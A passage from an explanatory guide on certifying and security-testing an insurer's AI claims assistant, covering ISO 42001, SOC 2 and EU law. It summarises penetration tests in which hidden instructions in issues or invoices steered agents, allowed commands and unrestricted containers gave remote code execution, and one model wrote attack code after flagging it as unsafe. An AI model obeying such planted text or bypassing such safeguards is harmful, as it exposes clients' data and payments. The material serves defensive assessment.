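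A certificate covers an organisation and what it runs, and a contractor does not run its client's business. *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (Manimbo and Sigman, 2026) explains that the scope of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate specifies the applicant's role (user, provider or developer), the function the AI supports and the AI systems covered. The software firm could get a certificate as a developer, but the mailbox, the clerks' accounts and the £500 limit belong to the insurer, which would need its own certificate as a user. This reasoning applies to a builder that leaves at handover, but not to one that hosts the assistant and runs it as a service. Either kind of builder can still certify its own development work.

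A new system also has no operating history for a SOC 2 Type II report to cover, so the insurer cannot get one on the assistant before it goes live. If the assistant goes live on 1 January and the auditor examines three months, the insurer might read the report in May. With a twelve-month period, it would wait until the following year. In the meantime, the builder may have a Type II report on its development controls, which were running before the project began. The insurer can also send every payment to a clerk for the first three months and build up its own record.

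Cost is a stronger argument, because it can recur with every deployment and every major change. How often depends on the scheme. A certificate for a firm's management system survives ordinary changes to the software, but a certificate for one agent may not. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How to Choose the Right AI Standard* (2026) attributes the extra cost of certifiable standards partly to stricter preparation and higher auditor fees. It also describes a firm that certifies the AI features of one product, then finds that a large customer wants a different audit and has to change the scope or start again. Buying a copy of a standard is cheap by comparison. DIN, the German standards body, sells the draft European cybersecurity standard for AI from €149.80 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Following the standard costs far more, but a careful builder would do most of that work anyway.

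A builder's assessment of its own work is not independent. If anything, that is a reason to seek certification. It supports building to the standard without certifying only when the insurer sends its own testers to get an independent view.

Finally, only the client can accept risk to its own data and customers. This limits what a certificate can do, but it is not a reason to go without one. The insurer's acceptance also should not excuse the builder from flaws that the insurer had no way to see.

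*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) uses cash-machine fraud to show what happens when the wrong party bears a loss. American banks generally had to refund customers who disputed a withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could generally refuse by claiming that their machines were secure and the customer must be mistaken or lying. The British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff grew careless. Anderson and Moore conclude that liability belongs with whoever can best manage the risk. By that rule, the builder of the claims assistant should be liable for a faulty payment check, and the insurer for a limit set too high. An insurer that used a certificate to dismiss a policyholder's complaint about a leak would be repeating the British banks' mistake.

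### When builders do certify

Vendors of finished products often do certify. Manimbo and Sigman, who work for the auditing firm Schellman, report that the firms adopting ISO/IEC 42001 include makers of large models, software-as-a-service companies, law firms, advertising agencies and medical device firms.

Some buyers will not sign without a report. *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals* (Constantin, 2026) describes an advertisement driven around New York on a truck during a technology fair. It showed a man panicking because a prospective customer had just asked for SOC 2. Scytale, which paid for the truck, sells compliance software and so has a reason to exaggerate the panic, but the joke depends on its audience recognizing the situation. If a buyer's rules require a report, arguing about its scope will not help the vendor. The Cloud Security Alliance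 advises choosing a certifiable standard if customers expect that kind of proof.

A builder should certify a system that it keeps operating for many clients. If it hands a system over to one client, it should build to a standard instead. Certifying a system makes sense only if the builder both operates it and has many clients for it, because a firm that operates a system for a single client has nobody to share the cost with, and a firm that hands copies of its software to fifty clients can't certify the fifty places where it runs. A bespoke builder with many clients may still sensibly certify its own management system, because that part of the evidence is the same for all of them.

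### One system and fifty clients

The Cloud Security Alliance gives no prices for audits, and quotations vary with the size of the firm and the scope, so the figures below are invented. They include the time of the clients' staff, which buyers often forget to count. In this example, each client spends £6,000 a year reviewing an uncertified builder's evidence and £2,000 reviewing a certified builder's, because somebody still has to read the report and check its scope. The client still tests its own installation even if the builder is certified.

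| Yearly cost | One bespoke system, no certificate | One bespoke system, certified | Fifty clients, no certificate | Fifty clients, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder keeps its evidence | £15,000 | £15,000 | £15,000 | £15,000 |
| Builder's penetration test | £20,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Audit and preparation | – | £60,000 | – | £60,000 |
| Clients review the evidence | £6,000 | £2,000 | £300,000 | £100,000 |
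| Clients test their installations | £8,000 | £8,000 | £400,000 | £400,000 |
| Total | £49,000 | £105,000 | £735,000 | £595,000 |
| Total per client | £49,000 | £105,000 | £14,700 | £11,900 |

Certification more than doubles the cost of the bespoke system and cuts the cost of the shared product by about a fifth. Let *C* be the yearly price of certification and *d* the amount that it saves on each client's review. It pays for itself when the number of clients *n* satisfies

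*n* > *C* / *d*.

Here *C* is £60,000 and *d* is £4,000, so the break-even point is 15 clients. It would be about eight if the audit cost half as much and 30 if it cost twice as much, so the exact price matters little for builders with very few or very many clients. For one bespoke system, certification would have to cost less than £4,000 a year to be worthwhile on these terms.

The formula assumes that one certificate covers every client. If each client's installation needed its own certificate, fifty certificates would cost £3 million and save £200,000.

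The builder pays for the audit, but its clients get most of the saving. If only £1,000 of each £4,000 is the builder's own staff time, the audit saves it £50,000 across fifty clients, against a bill of £60,000. A builder in that position certifies to win contracts, and one extra contract with a profit of more than £10,000 a year makes up the difference. This may be why prospective clients tend to demand a SOC 2 report in the middle of a sale.

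### Certificates as signals

The saving on review is only part of a certificate's value, because clients cannot see how secure a product is. Anderson and Moore compare this to the used-car market. In George Akerlof's example, a town has 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones, "lemons", worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which is which, but the buyers do not. A buyer might offer the average, $1,500, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so the good cars leave the market and the price falls to nearly $1,000. Software buyers likewise won't pay extra for security they cannot measure, so vendors have little reason to invest in it. The software market is worse in one respect, since vendors often don't know how secure their own products are.

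A certificate can help if it is harder for a careless firm to get than for a careful one. Suppose that it costs a careful builder *a* to obtain and a careless builder *b*, because the careless firm has to repair its practices first, and that it brings in extra profit *V*. Only the careful builder will buy one when

*a* < *V* < *b*.

In an invented example, certification is worth £70,000 to any builder, but it costs a careful one £40,000 and a careless one £100,000. The careful builder gains £30,000 by certifying, and the careless one would lose £30,000. A client who sees the certificate can therefore infer that the firm is probably careful, even without reading the report.

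Suppose the builder can choose its auditor, as it does for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. If the careless builder finds a lenient auditor that accepts thin documents, its cost may fall from £100,000 to £50,000. It then buys the certificate too, so the certificate no longer distinguishes the two firms. Anderson and Moore warn that a race to the bottom can easily ruin certification markets, because dubious firms are more eager to buy certificates and ordinary firms shop around for the easiest deal. They cite early evidence from certified websites that this was already happening.

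Accreditation and professional rules help to keep *b* high but do not remove the auditor's interest in repeat business. The obvious remedy is for the buyer to choose and pay the auditor, and a bespoke client is better placed to do this. The insurer is the only buyer, so it gets the whole benefit and can hire whom it likes. Fifty clients of one product would each prefer that another client paid. Anderson and Moore describe a model by the economist Hal Varian with the same result: where security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, as testing may, the party with the best ratio of benefit to cost does the work and the others free-ride. Vendors pay for their own audits partly because their clients can't organise themselves to do it.

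So the clients who most need a signal get the weaker one. The insurer with a bespoke system needs signals less because it can inspect the builder's files.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

European law makes building to a standard the normal route for many AI systems, including risky ones. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, and others have uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and education. Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into service, its provider (roughly, the party that releases it under its own name) must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. An organisation that uses the system is called a deployer.

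The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out a procedure that depends on the type of system. For seven of the eight groups in Annex III, the provider assesses itself by "internal control", with no outside body. In the eighth group, biometrics (such as face recognition), a provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may choose self-assessment, but one that has not must use a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated. For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the procedure that the product's own law requires. The Commission may extend outside assessment to the other seven groups, but has to consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

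A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support a law. Once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The provider then doesn't have to develop and defend its own interpretation of those requirements, but the presumption is not a certificate, and the authorities can still investigate.

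The claims assistant probably falls outside these rules. Annex III's entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, not the payment of windscreen claims. The insurer could change that by using the assistant for a new purpose.

### How a client becomes the provider

Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a client takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the insurer adapted the claims assistant to help set premiums for health cover, the insurer would probably become the provider of a high-risk system that it did not write.

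The builder would then have to cooperate by providing enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But it has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Builders have reason to put this restriction in every contract, so an insurer that plans to put the assistant to a high-risk use should check for it before signing.

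A client may be the provider from the start. The definition of a provider reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* page includes an organisation that "has an AI system … developed" and puts it into service under its own name. An insurer that commissions a bespoke system for health pricing and launches it under its own brand seems to fit. The insurer would then be responsible for the legal assessment, and the builder would be a supplier. For high-risk systems, the Act requires a written agreement between provider and supplier on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. In this case the legal division matches the one in the argument about environments, because the party that puts the system into use is responsible for it.

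Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the current user goes on using the system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. If the retailer also starts using it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds in their attendance records and adds analysis of video interviews, it has probably made a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only adjusts the scoring weights through the vendor's settings page, or if the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version. Much then depends on whether the first assessment anticipated the change. The paper comes from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and it had support from some of them, but its examples follow the text of the Act closely enough to be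 useful.

A builder of a high-risk version of the assistant could therefore assess it for payments of up to £500 or up to £5,000. The wider assessment costs more at the start, but under the narrower one the client risks becoming the provider if it raises the limit above £500.

Schnurr also shows where this scheme fails. In his hospital example, one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. A planned update improves the first system and would probably not count as a substantial modification, but it may degrade the second, even though nobody has changed it. An insurer that fed the assistant's output into a fraud-scoring system could face the same problem even if every assessment was in order.

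### A cybersecurity standard that is not ready

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their use or performance, but builders do not yet have a harmonised standard for it. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission in 2023 asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the necessary standards. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025.

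The delay in standards helped postpone parts of the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites late standards as one reason that compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The rules for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

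One harmonised standard is in place: EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN and CENELEC adopted in July 2026 and which took legal effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert gives both dates). It changes little for security, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". The presumption of conformity covers only Article 17, on quality management systems, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) points out. A provider with excellent procedures whose assistant obeys instructions planted in invoices would get no help from the standard under Article 15.

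The standard meant for Article 15 is prEN 18282, where "pr" marks a draft. Public comments closed on 15 July 2026, and in late October the briefing for the European Parliament still listed EN 18286 as the only harmonised standard published. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), carries a warning that nobody should yet refer to it as a European Standard. The final standard may be published quickly, because CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows publication straight after a positive consultation, without the usual formal vote. Comments would then be held for the next version, so the first edition could be published with known objections unanswered.

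The gap affects some providers more than others. Most Annex III providers will assess themselves whether or not the standard exists, so without it they lose only the presumption of conformity. A biometrics provider without a full set of harmonised standards must go to a notified body. Likewise, some manufacturers of regulated products may skip outside assessment only if harmonised standards or official substitutes cover all the Act's technical requirements.

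In the meantime, builders can use ETSI EN 304 223. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes 13 principles across five stages of a system's life, which vendors, integrators and operators can share as a baseline. The standard covers indirect prompt injection. Following it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a companion document on how to assess conformity with the standard was still in development in January 2026. The ETSI committee's chair told Help Net Security that organisations can have "full confidence" in the resulting systems. However, prEN 18282 states that its own measures cannot guarantee protection against every attack.

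### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act follows the same pattern. It covers products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network, whether or not they contain AI. The manufacturer is whoever markets a product under its own name, even if another firm developed it. Most manufacturers assess their own products. Makers of certain "important" products, such as browsers and password managers, may do so only if they fully apply harmonised standards or an accepted equivalent. Firewalls are among the products that always need outside assessment.

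| | AI Act, high-risk systems | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI with listed uses, or in regulated products | Hardware and software products with digital elements |
| Who answers | The provider | The manufacturer |
| Usual assessment | Provider's own, for most listed uses | Manufacturer's own |
| First standard published | EN 18286, on quality management | General principles of product cybersecurity |
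| Main dates | December 2027 and August 2028 | Reporting since September 2026; the rest in December 2027 |

The Brussels Times' *EU unveils guidance for businesses to tackle sweeping new cybersecurity demands* gives the dates for the second law, the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act's first standard came out on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 others are on the way, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The Act also covers cloud services that support a product's functions, such as remote control of a smart lock. A claims assistant that customers reach only by email is probably outside the Act, because they have no product to install. If the insurer offered a phone app for uploading photographs of windscreens, the app and its cloud functions could fall within the Act, and the insurer could count as the manufacturer.

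The Digital Omnibus deems a high-risk AI system to comply with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if the system is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that Act's essential requirements. This applies only so far as the manufacturer's declaration covers the Article 15 requirements. For some providers, complying this way may be more practical than waiting for EN 18282.

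### When "built to the standard" is an empty phrase

The insurer's security team fairly complains that anybody can write "built to the standard" in a proposal. The phrase may refer to a draft, an old edition or only the requirements the builder found convenient, and without a third party nobody has checked the claim.

The draft prEN 18282 lets a provider use another measure where a technique is not reasonably attainable, and justify it in the documentation. According to the contents list, threats specific to generative AI, the kind the claims assistant faces, take up about one page of some 55. The clause on acceptance criteria for tests shares a single page with several others. A short clause could still contain a strict rule, but the insurer shouldn't count on it setting a maximum success rate for doctored invoices.

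The same draft also describes what would make the claim checkable. Separate clauses cover how to document the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures, tests and instructions for use, and which events during the system's life should trigger new tests. The builder can give the insurer this documentation whether or not the law requires it.

| Empty claim | Evidence to ask for | How the insurer checks it |
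|---|---|---|
| "We follow ETSI EN 304 223" | The edition, and an entry for every requirement: met, not met or not applicable, with reasons | Picks entries at random and asks for proof |
| "We considered the threats" | A dated threat model that names the mailbox, the payment function and dishonest repairers | Compares it with the installed system |
| "We tested for prompt injection" | Version, distinct attacks, tries, successes, and a pass mark set beforehand | Repeats some attacks and adds its own |
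| "Payments are limited" | The code and the results of direct calls | Calls the payment function |
| "We retest after changes" | A list of changes with the tests run after each | Asks about the latest change |

Checking a sample takes little time. If 12 of the file's 60 entries are false, an insurer that checks ten at random has about a 91% chance of finding at least one false entry. The insurer should choose the ten after the builder delivers the file, so that the builder cannot prepare only those entries. If it finds a false entry, it has reason enough to check the rest.

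The builder should also sign the file, and the contract should make its statements binding, so that a false entry is a breach of contract. Where the standard sets no pass mark, the parties have to write their own. For example, the claims assistant might have to process 3,000 varied invoices, at least 300 of them distinct attacks, without making any payment to an account that is not on the policy record.

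## What reports of real tests show

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), by Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research, describes two penetration tests from 2025 on proprietary agent products. Most earlier research had looked at open-source agents. The team wanted to know whether companies with stricter coding rules and formal reviews produced safer agents, but in these two cases it found much the same weaknesses as in open-source ones.

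### An assistant that repairs code

One product was a coding assistant that worked on GitHub, a website where programmers store code in "repositories" and discuss faults in threads called issues. To ask for help, a developer put a special tag on an issue. The assistant then copied the repository to its own servers, where one or more agents read the issue and its comments, looked for the faulty code and suggested a repair. If the developer had switched on editing, more agents wrote the new code. A judging step chose one of the agents' answers, and the assistant posted it for the developer to review.

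The testers had the application's code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a copy of the assistant in an isolated environment. They thought a determined outsider could have worked out similar information just by using the product, though more slowly.

They assumed two kinds of attacker. A "contributor" could read a repository and open issues in it, as anyone can on an open project, but could not change the code. An "owner" could also change the code in at least one repository that used the assistant. Neither could see the assistant's instructions or inner workings. Both wanted to tamper with repositories they did not control, or to take over the servers that ran the assistant.

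A contributor had enough access to do both. The assistant compared the error described in an issue with the actual code, but when the two disagreed it often treated the issue as correct. An attacker could therefore invent an error, get the assistant to change its own copy of the code to match, and influence the repair it recommended. When an attack failed, the assistant's reply explained much of what had happened. Attackers could practise on a repository of their own before trying a valuable one.

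The assistant could also run commands on its server, but only from an approved list. The developers had drawn up the list from commands common in benchmark tests, leaving out those they considered dangerous. Some of the remaining commands had little-known features that could start other programs. The testers used these to run any code they liked and to open a connection from the server to a machine they controlled. From there they could reach storage that held copies of other subscribers' repositories, so a single issue written by a stranger could expose the code of customers who had never seen the issue.

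These were 2025 models, and newer ones may be harder to fool, but a better model would not have changed what the approved commands could do or what the server could reach.

### What the developers relied on

After the tests, the researchers asked the developers what protections they had put in place. The team behind the GitHub assistant replied that a user who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent".

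The tests undermined this reply because GitHub lets people format text so that some words are hidden on the page but remain in the raw text, which is what the assistant read. The developer who tagged the issue could approve something that looked harmless without seeing the instructions inside it. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that user approval is not a reliable security boundary. Another problem with the team's reply is that users can consent only on their own behalf, and nobody who tagged an issue had authority over the other subscribers' repositories.

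If the builder of the claims assistant took the same position, it would tell the insurer that a clerk who opens a claim accepts whatever the assistant does next. But when the clerk opens an invoice for a windscreen, the assistant also reads white text at the bottom that the clerk doesn't see.

A development team, apparently the same one, also assumed that the company's existing cloud defences were good enough because they had long protected ordinary applications. Those defences logged activity and looked for anything unusual, but the attack did not trigger them because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service. The defences may well have worked as designed, but the team was wrong to assume they covered a program that takes instructions from outsiders and acts with internal access. Some logs also omitted the agents' sequence of decisions and actions, which would have made an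 attack hard to reconstruct.

When a builder or cloud company tells the insurer that it monitors the system, the insurer should ask whether the monitoring would detect misbehavior by the assistant itself. The insurer's testers can find out by making the assistant do something harmless but forbidden, such as looking up a made-up policy it has no reason to read, and seeing whether anyone reports it.

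### A platform that left safeguards to its users

The other product let customers of an AI service design their own agents with ready-made or custom tools, test them in a chat window and publish them at a public address. The researchers looked at whether an attacker with an ordinary, legitimate account could get out of the agent's environment and into the company's systems. They ignored the possibility that this user might publish a deliberately harmful agent, since that would not be a flaw in the platform.

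Two of the tools could run program code. The developers had placed few restrictions on them, because they saw the product as a place to experiment and expected users to add safeguards before using an agent for real work. The testers asked the model for code that would give them remote control of the server. The model identified the code as possibly unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. The tool for writing new tools was even easier to exploit, because its debugging page ran the user's code directly, bypassing any caution trained into the model.

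The agents ran in a container, a packaged environment meant to isolate one program from others. The container did not limit outgoing connections, and it held security certificates and details of internal services. It also kept data between sessions, so one user could find files left by another.

The developers had left safeguards to users. A careful user could have added checks to an agent, but only the developers could have blocked the container's outgoing connections or emptied its storage. The attacker in this test was also a user, so safeguards that depend on users would not have helped.

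Eykholt and colleagues disclosed the flaws to the companies' relevant staff, but they do not report a retest of either product. To judge whether agents have improved since, they examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. It had more defences than either product, including lists of approved people and tools, and containers for risky actions. But its rules applied at several levels, with a complicated order of precedence. A user could easily write a valid policy that didn't do what they intended, and an audit might miss the mistake because the policy was valid. The assistant's main session also ran outside any container by default. The researchers conclude that developers and users can't be expected to master all this, and call for ready-made protections that developers can plug in, such as hardened containers.

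The two tests show that commercial products can go through internal review and still have flaws of this kind. They don't show how common the flaws are, because the IBM team tests systems regularly and chose these two to write about, and a test that found nothing would have given the team less to report. OpenClaw is a different sort of product, so its results are little evidence of whether proprietary agents have improved.

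### Refunds, medicines and passwords

*Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026), from Kroll, a consultancy that sells security testing, describes more cases in less detail. One of the five clients it covers, a retailer, runs a system very like the claims assistant. Customers upload a picture of a receipt or invoice to ask for a refund. The application checks that the purchase exists, then pays automatically or, if anything looks odd, sends the request to a person. Kroll's testers laid text over the picture of an invoice, and the checking agent approved the refund at once instead of sending it for review.

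Manual review was the safeguard in that design, but the model decided who went through it. The insurer has the same weakness if the claims assistant chooses which claims a clerk sees. The insurer can remove most of this weakness by having ordinary code make that choice based on the claim amount and the policy record.

An online pharmacy used a filter to catch hostile prompts to its chatbot, but Kroll's testers got past it and made the chatbot give inaccurate information about medicines. In a third case, a telephone agent checked callers' identity by asking about their past transactions, and could then reset their passwords. Kroll noted that a successful injection might disclose the transactions and let the attacker take over an account, but judged the design to be within the client's risk tolerance because human call-centre staff had followed the same process for years. That reasoning is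 questionable, because a caller who finds a phrase that works on the agent can use it on every account, whereas one who persuades a member of staff has to start again with the next.

The case closest to the insurer's position is a retailer that had another firm build its chatbot, which connects to the retailer's customer records. Before launch, the retailer itself hired Kroll to test the chatbot's safeguards and look for gaps in the retailer's own requirements.

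Kroll completed more than 100 assessments of systems with generative AI components in 2025 and says it often found prompt injection vulnerabilities. It does not say how often, or how many clients fixed them.

### How often testers find serious flaws

Other firms do publish rates, and the most quoted come from Cobalt, which provides penetration tests through an online platform. According to Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026), testers rated 32% of their findings in AI and LLM applications as high risk, compared with 12% of findings in all tests. The figure for AI was also 32% in Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025), where the equivalent category was findings rated high or critical.

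Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) is based on a dataset that Cyentia analysed for Cobalt, covering more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. The published summaries do not say how many of those tests involved AI, but Cobalt's percentages give some indication of the number of AI findings. Cobalt sorts these findings into five groups and reports each group's share of the total and the percentage of the group that is severe. Prompt injection, for example, accounts for 37.6% of the findings, and 34.4% of those are severe. The rarest group accounts for 0.5%, and half of those are severe. The smallest whole numbers that fit all ten percentages add up to about 400 findings, although a multiple of 400 would fit as well.

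If the true number is near 400, chance alone could move the 32% by about five points either way, which is too little to explain the gap with ordinary software. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because several findings often come from the same application.

A higher share of serious findings does not necessarily mean a larger number of them. Suppose a test of an ordinary web application produces 25 findings, three of them serious, and a test of an AI application produces six, two of them serious. The serious share is 12% for the web application and 33% for the AI application, even though the web application has the larger number of serious flaws. Conventional tests can turn up long lists of minor configuration faults, which lower the percentage.

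CyberCX (2026), an Australian security company that is part of Accenture, reports that half of its penetration tests of AI applications in 2025 had at least one severe finding, almost double the rate for web applications. It uses "severe" to mean that an attacker who found the weaknesses first could have hacked the organisation.

BreachLock's *Penetration Testing Intelligence Report* (2026) gives a much lower figure, with testers rating 12.7% of the findings in the company's first formal AI tests as critical or high. BreachLock's founder calls the sample "early" but says this share is higher than for anything else the company tests.

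| Firm | Data behind its figures | What it counts | AI applications | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | Over 16,500 tests in five years | Share of findings that are high risk | 32% | 12% of all findings |
| CyberCX | Over 7,500 assessments in three years | Share of tests with a severe finding | 50% | 29% of all assessments in 2025 |
| BreachLock | 4,970 tests in a year | Share of findings that are critical or high | 12.7% | Lower for its other types of test |
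| Kroll | Over 100 assessments with generative AI in 2025 | No rate given | Prompt injection "frequently" | None |

The firms probably count findings differently. BreachLock reports 531,770 findings, or about 107 per test, while CyberCX reports about 70,000, or about nine per test. BreachLock explains that tests of large internal networks produce very many findings about encryption and file-sharing services. Comparing its percentages with Cobalt's therefore doesn't show which firm's clients are safer.

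All three sets of rates point in the same direction, which is some reassurance. But the firms all have an interest in the result, since each sells the tests it reports on, and each decides for itself what counts as severe. The applications also weren't chosen at random. Companies pay for a test because a customer asked for one, a launch is near or something has worried them. Untested applications may be worse than these, or they may be harmless. The rates apply only to the systems these firms tested, so an insurer can't read them as the chance that its own assistant has a serious flaw.

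### How often clients repair them

Cobalt's clients had repaired 38.4% of the high-risk findings in AI applications, the lowest rate for any type of test. The rate for APIs was 77.3%. Cyentia reports that the AI rate was 21% a year earlier, and that the typical organisation repairs 86% of its high-risk findings. The API rate is a fairer comparison than the 86%, which describes a typical client, while the AI and API rates describe pools of findings. Cobalt says that two high-risk AI flaws stay open for every one repaired, but its 38.4% repair rate implies about 1.6.

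Cobalt reports that the median time to repair a high-risk AI finding rose from 19 days in 2025 to 36 in 2026. It says clients used to repair only the easy flaws and have now started on the difficult ones, which need design changes or help from a supplier. This is plausible because the share of findings repaired also rose, but clients may simply have become slower. The comparison is also shaky because Cobalt called the 19 days a mean rather than a median in its 2025 edition.

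The median organisation takes 39 days to repair high-risk findings in general, according to Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report*. Unlike other high-risk flaws, most high-risk AI flaws don't get repaired, but those that do seem to take about as long.

Average repair times leave out every finding that is still open. Cobalt's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) recommends using the half-life, which also takes account of unrepaired findings. The half-life is roughly the time an organisation needs to repair half of its high-risk findings. The best organisations take 10 days and the slowest tenth take 249. Only 38.4% of AI findings have been repaired, so as a group they have not reached the halfway point, and a client who sees only the 36-day average gets a far too optimistic picture.

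HackerOne (2026) found the same problem in data from the bug bounties it runs, in which companies pay outsiders who report flaws. Over two years, the average repair time for all software fell from 135 days to 62, while the number of valid reports still open rose by 131%. The number of valid reports about AI more than tripled over the same period.

BreachLock's repair rate is only 4.3% for all findings and 5.3% for critical ones. Here too the gap with Cobalt is so wide that the firms must differ in what they count or in how they learn about repairs. A client may fix a flaw and never tell the tester. It may also leave the flaw unfixed and limit the damage, for instance by lowering the assistant's payment cap to £50, or accept the risk in writing. According to Cobalt's 2025 edition, many organisations were in practice accepting the risk of some AI flaws. An insurer would want to know which of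 these had happened, but a pooled percentage doesn't distinguish between them.

### Why AI flaws stay open

In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the company's technology chief, Gunter Ollmann, attributes the low repair rate largely to problems inside the models, which customers often cannot fix directly. The previous year's edition likewise reported that clients could deal only with flaws that did not depend on an outside model provider.

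Practitioners interviewed for CSO Online's *Pen tests show AI security flaws far more severe than legacy software* (2026) put more of the blame on the companies that build and run the applications. Adrian Furtuna of Pentest-Tools.com says developers know the standard fix for an SQL injection but often have none for a prompt injection, so they do nothing. Benny Lakunishok of Zero Networks says AI projects involve engineering, security, legal, procurement and business teams, so nobody is clearly responsible for the fix. Both work for security companies, and neither offers measurements.

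The rise from 21% to 38% in one year fits their account better than Ollmann's. Better models may explain some of it, but clients evidently could have been repairing more than they were. Ollmann's own advice is to block the model's access to sensitive data instead of waiting for the supplier, which clients and builders can do themselves. Only the model provider can hope to fix a finding written as "the model obeyed the invoice", but the builder can repair one written as "an invoice can change the account that gets paid" this week. Describing the same attack the second way probably makes a repair more likely, although nobody seems to have measured this.

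### "It's not our problem"

Some flaws stay open because the parties disagree about who is responsible for fixing them. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* reports that when its author's company disclosed flaws in AI tools, vendors "almost universally" replied that it was not their problem. The company had spent six to eight months reporting these flaws, which let outsiders steal data, exploit AI-driven browsers or plant false entries in a system's memory.

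The vendors replied that they were responsible for the security of the model, but that prompt injection, website flaws, browser weaknesses and user error fell outside their security programmes. They often classed an attack as "social engineering" or misuse by the user, which would make it a trick played on a person rather than a defect in the product. The author grants that this may be technically defensible. The account names no vendor and gives only one side of the argument, so readers can't check how fairly it reports the replies.

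The vendors have a fair point about some of these cases. A model provider cannot guarantee that its model will ignore planted instructions, and it doesn't know that a customer has connected the model to a payment system with no upper limit. Microsoft uses similar reasoning in its published guidance, which makes customers responsible for addressing prompt injection in what they build. An insurer that reported a doctored invoice to its model provider could expect a similar answer.

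The argument is much weaker when the vendor also made the software around the model. A customer can't change how a vendor's browser separates one website from another, or who can write to a vendor's memory feature. The Security Boulevard article argues that makers of AI browsers and plug-in platforms should enforce isolation and permissions, and that organisations that build their own agents should be responsible for the design. The IBM test of the agent-building platform supports the first point, because only the company that ran the containers could have isolated them.

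A vendor's programme sets out which reports it will accept and perhaps pay for, so a flaw can be "outside our programme" and still be one that only the vendor can repair. A builder that gets this reply should ask separately whether the vendor plans to change anything, and by when. If the vendor doesn't, the builder has to work around the flaw or tell the insurer that it will remain.

The same uncertainty exists inside companies. In Cobalt's survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners, 57% of executives said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of practitioners agreed. And 78% of practitioners expected the security team to be blamed for an AI incident, although, according to Ollmann, security staff often cannot repair the cause. In HackerOne's survey of 111 security leaders, only 10% had a formal arrangement for who owns a wrong security decision made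 by an AI system. To check whether its builder meets the deadlines in the contract, the insurer should ask to see the dates on the repair tickets, because the director who signed the contract may mistakenly believe that everything is on time.

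## What controlled experiments show about the reliability of tests

A client who receives a clean penetration test report can't tell whether the system has no serious flaws or the testers missed them. Researchers can estimate how often testers miss flaws by planting some in a system and counting how many the testers find, or by sending several testers to the same network and comparing their reports. Most recent experiments use AI agents as the testers, because a person would be expensive to hire for a hundred repeats of the same job and would remember the answers. The targets were ordinary computer systems rather than AI applications, so only some of the results apply to the claims assistant.

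### The same test a hundred times

Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, set up a server with three deliberate weaknesses: a practice web shop open to SQL injection, a remote login with a weak password, and a publicly accessible file store containing a list of passwords. In March 2026, four AI models each attacked the server 100 times. Every run used the same instructions, which specified the tools and the order of attack, and was limited to 25 steps. A control program prompted any model that got stuck.

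| Model | Runs that exploited none | One | Two | All three | Commonest reason for falling short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 0 | 7 | 85 | Gave up when the server seemed to be offline |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 6 | 2 | 61 | The provider's overloaded service cut the run short |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 6 | 38 | 56 | Used up its 25 steps |
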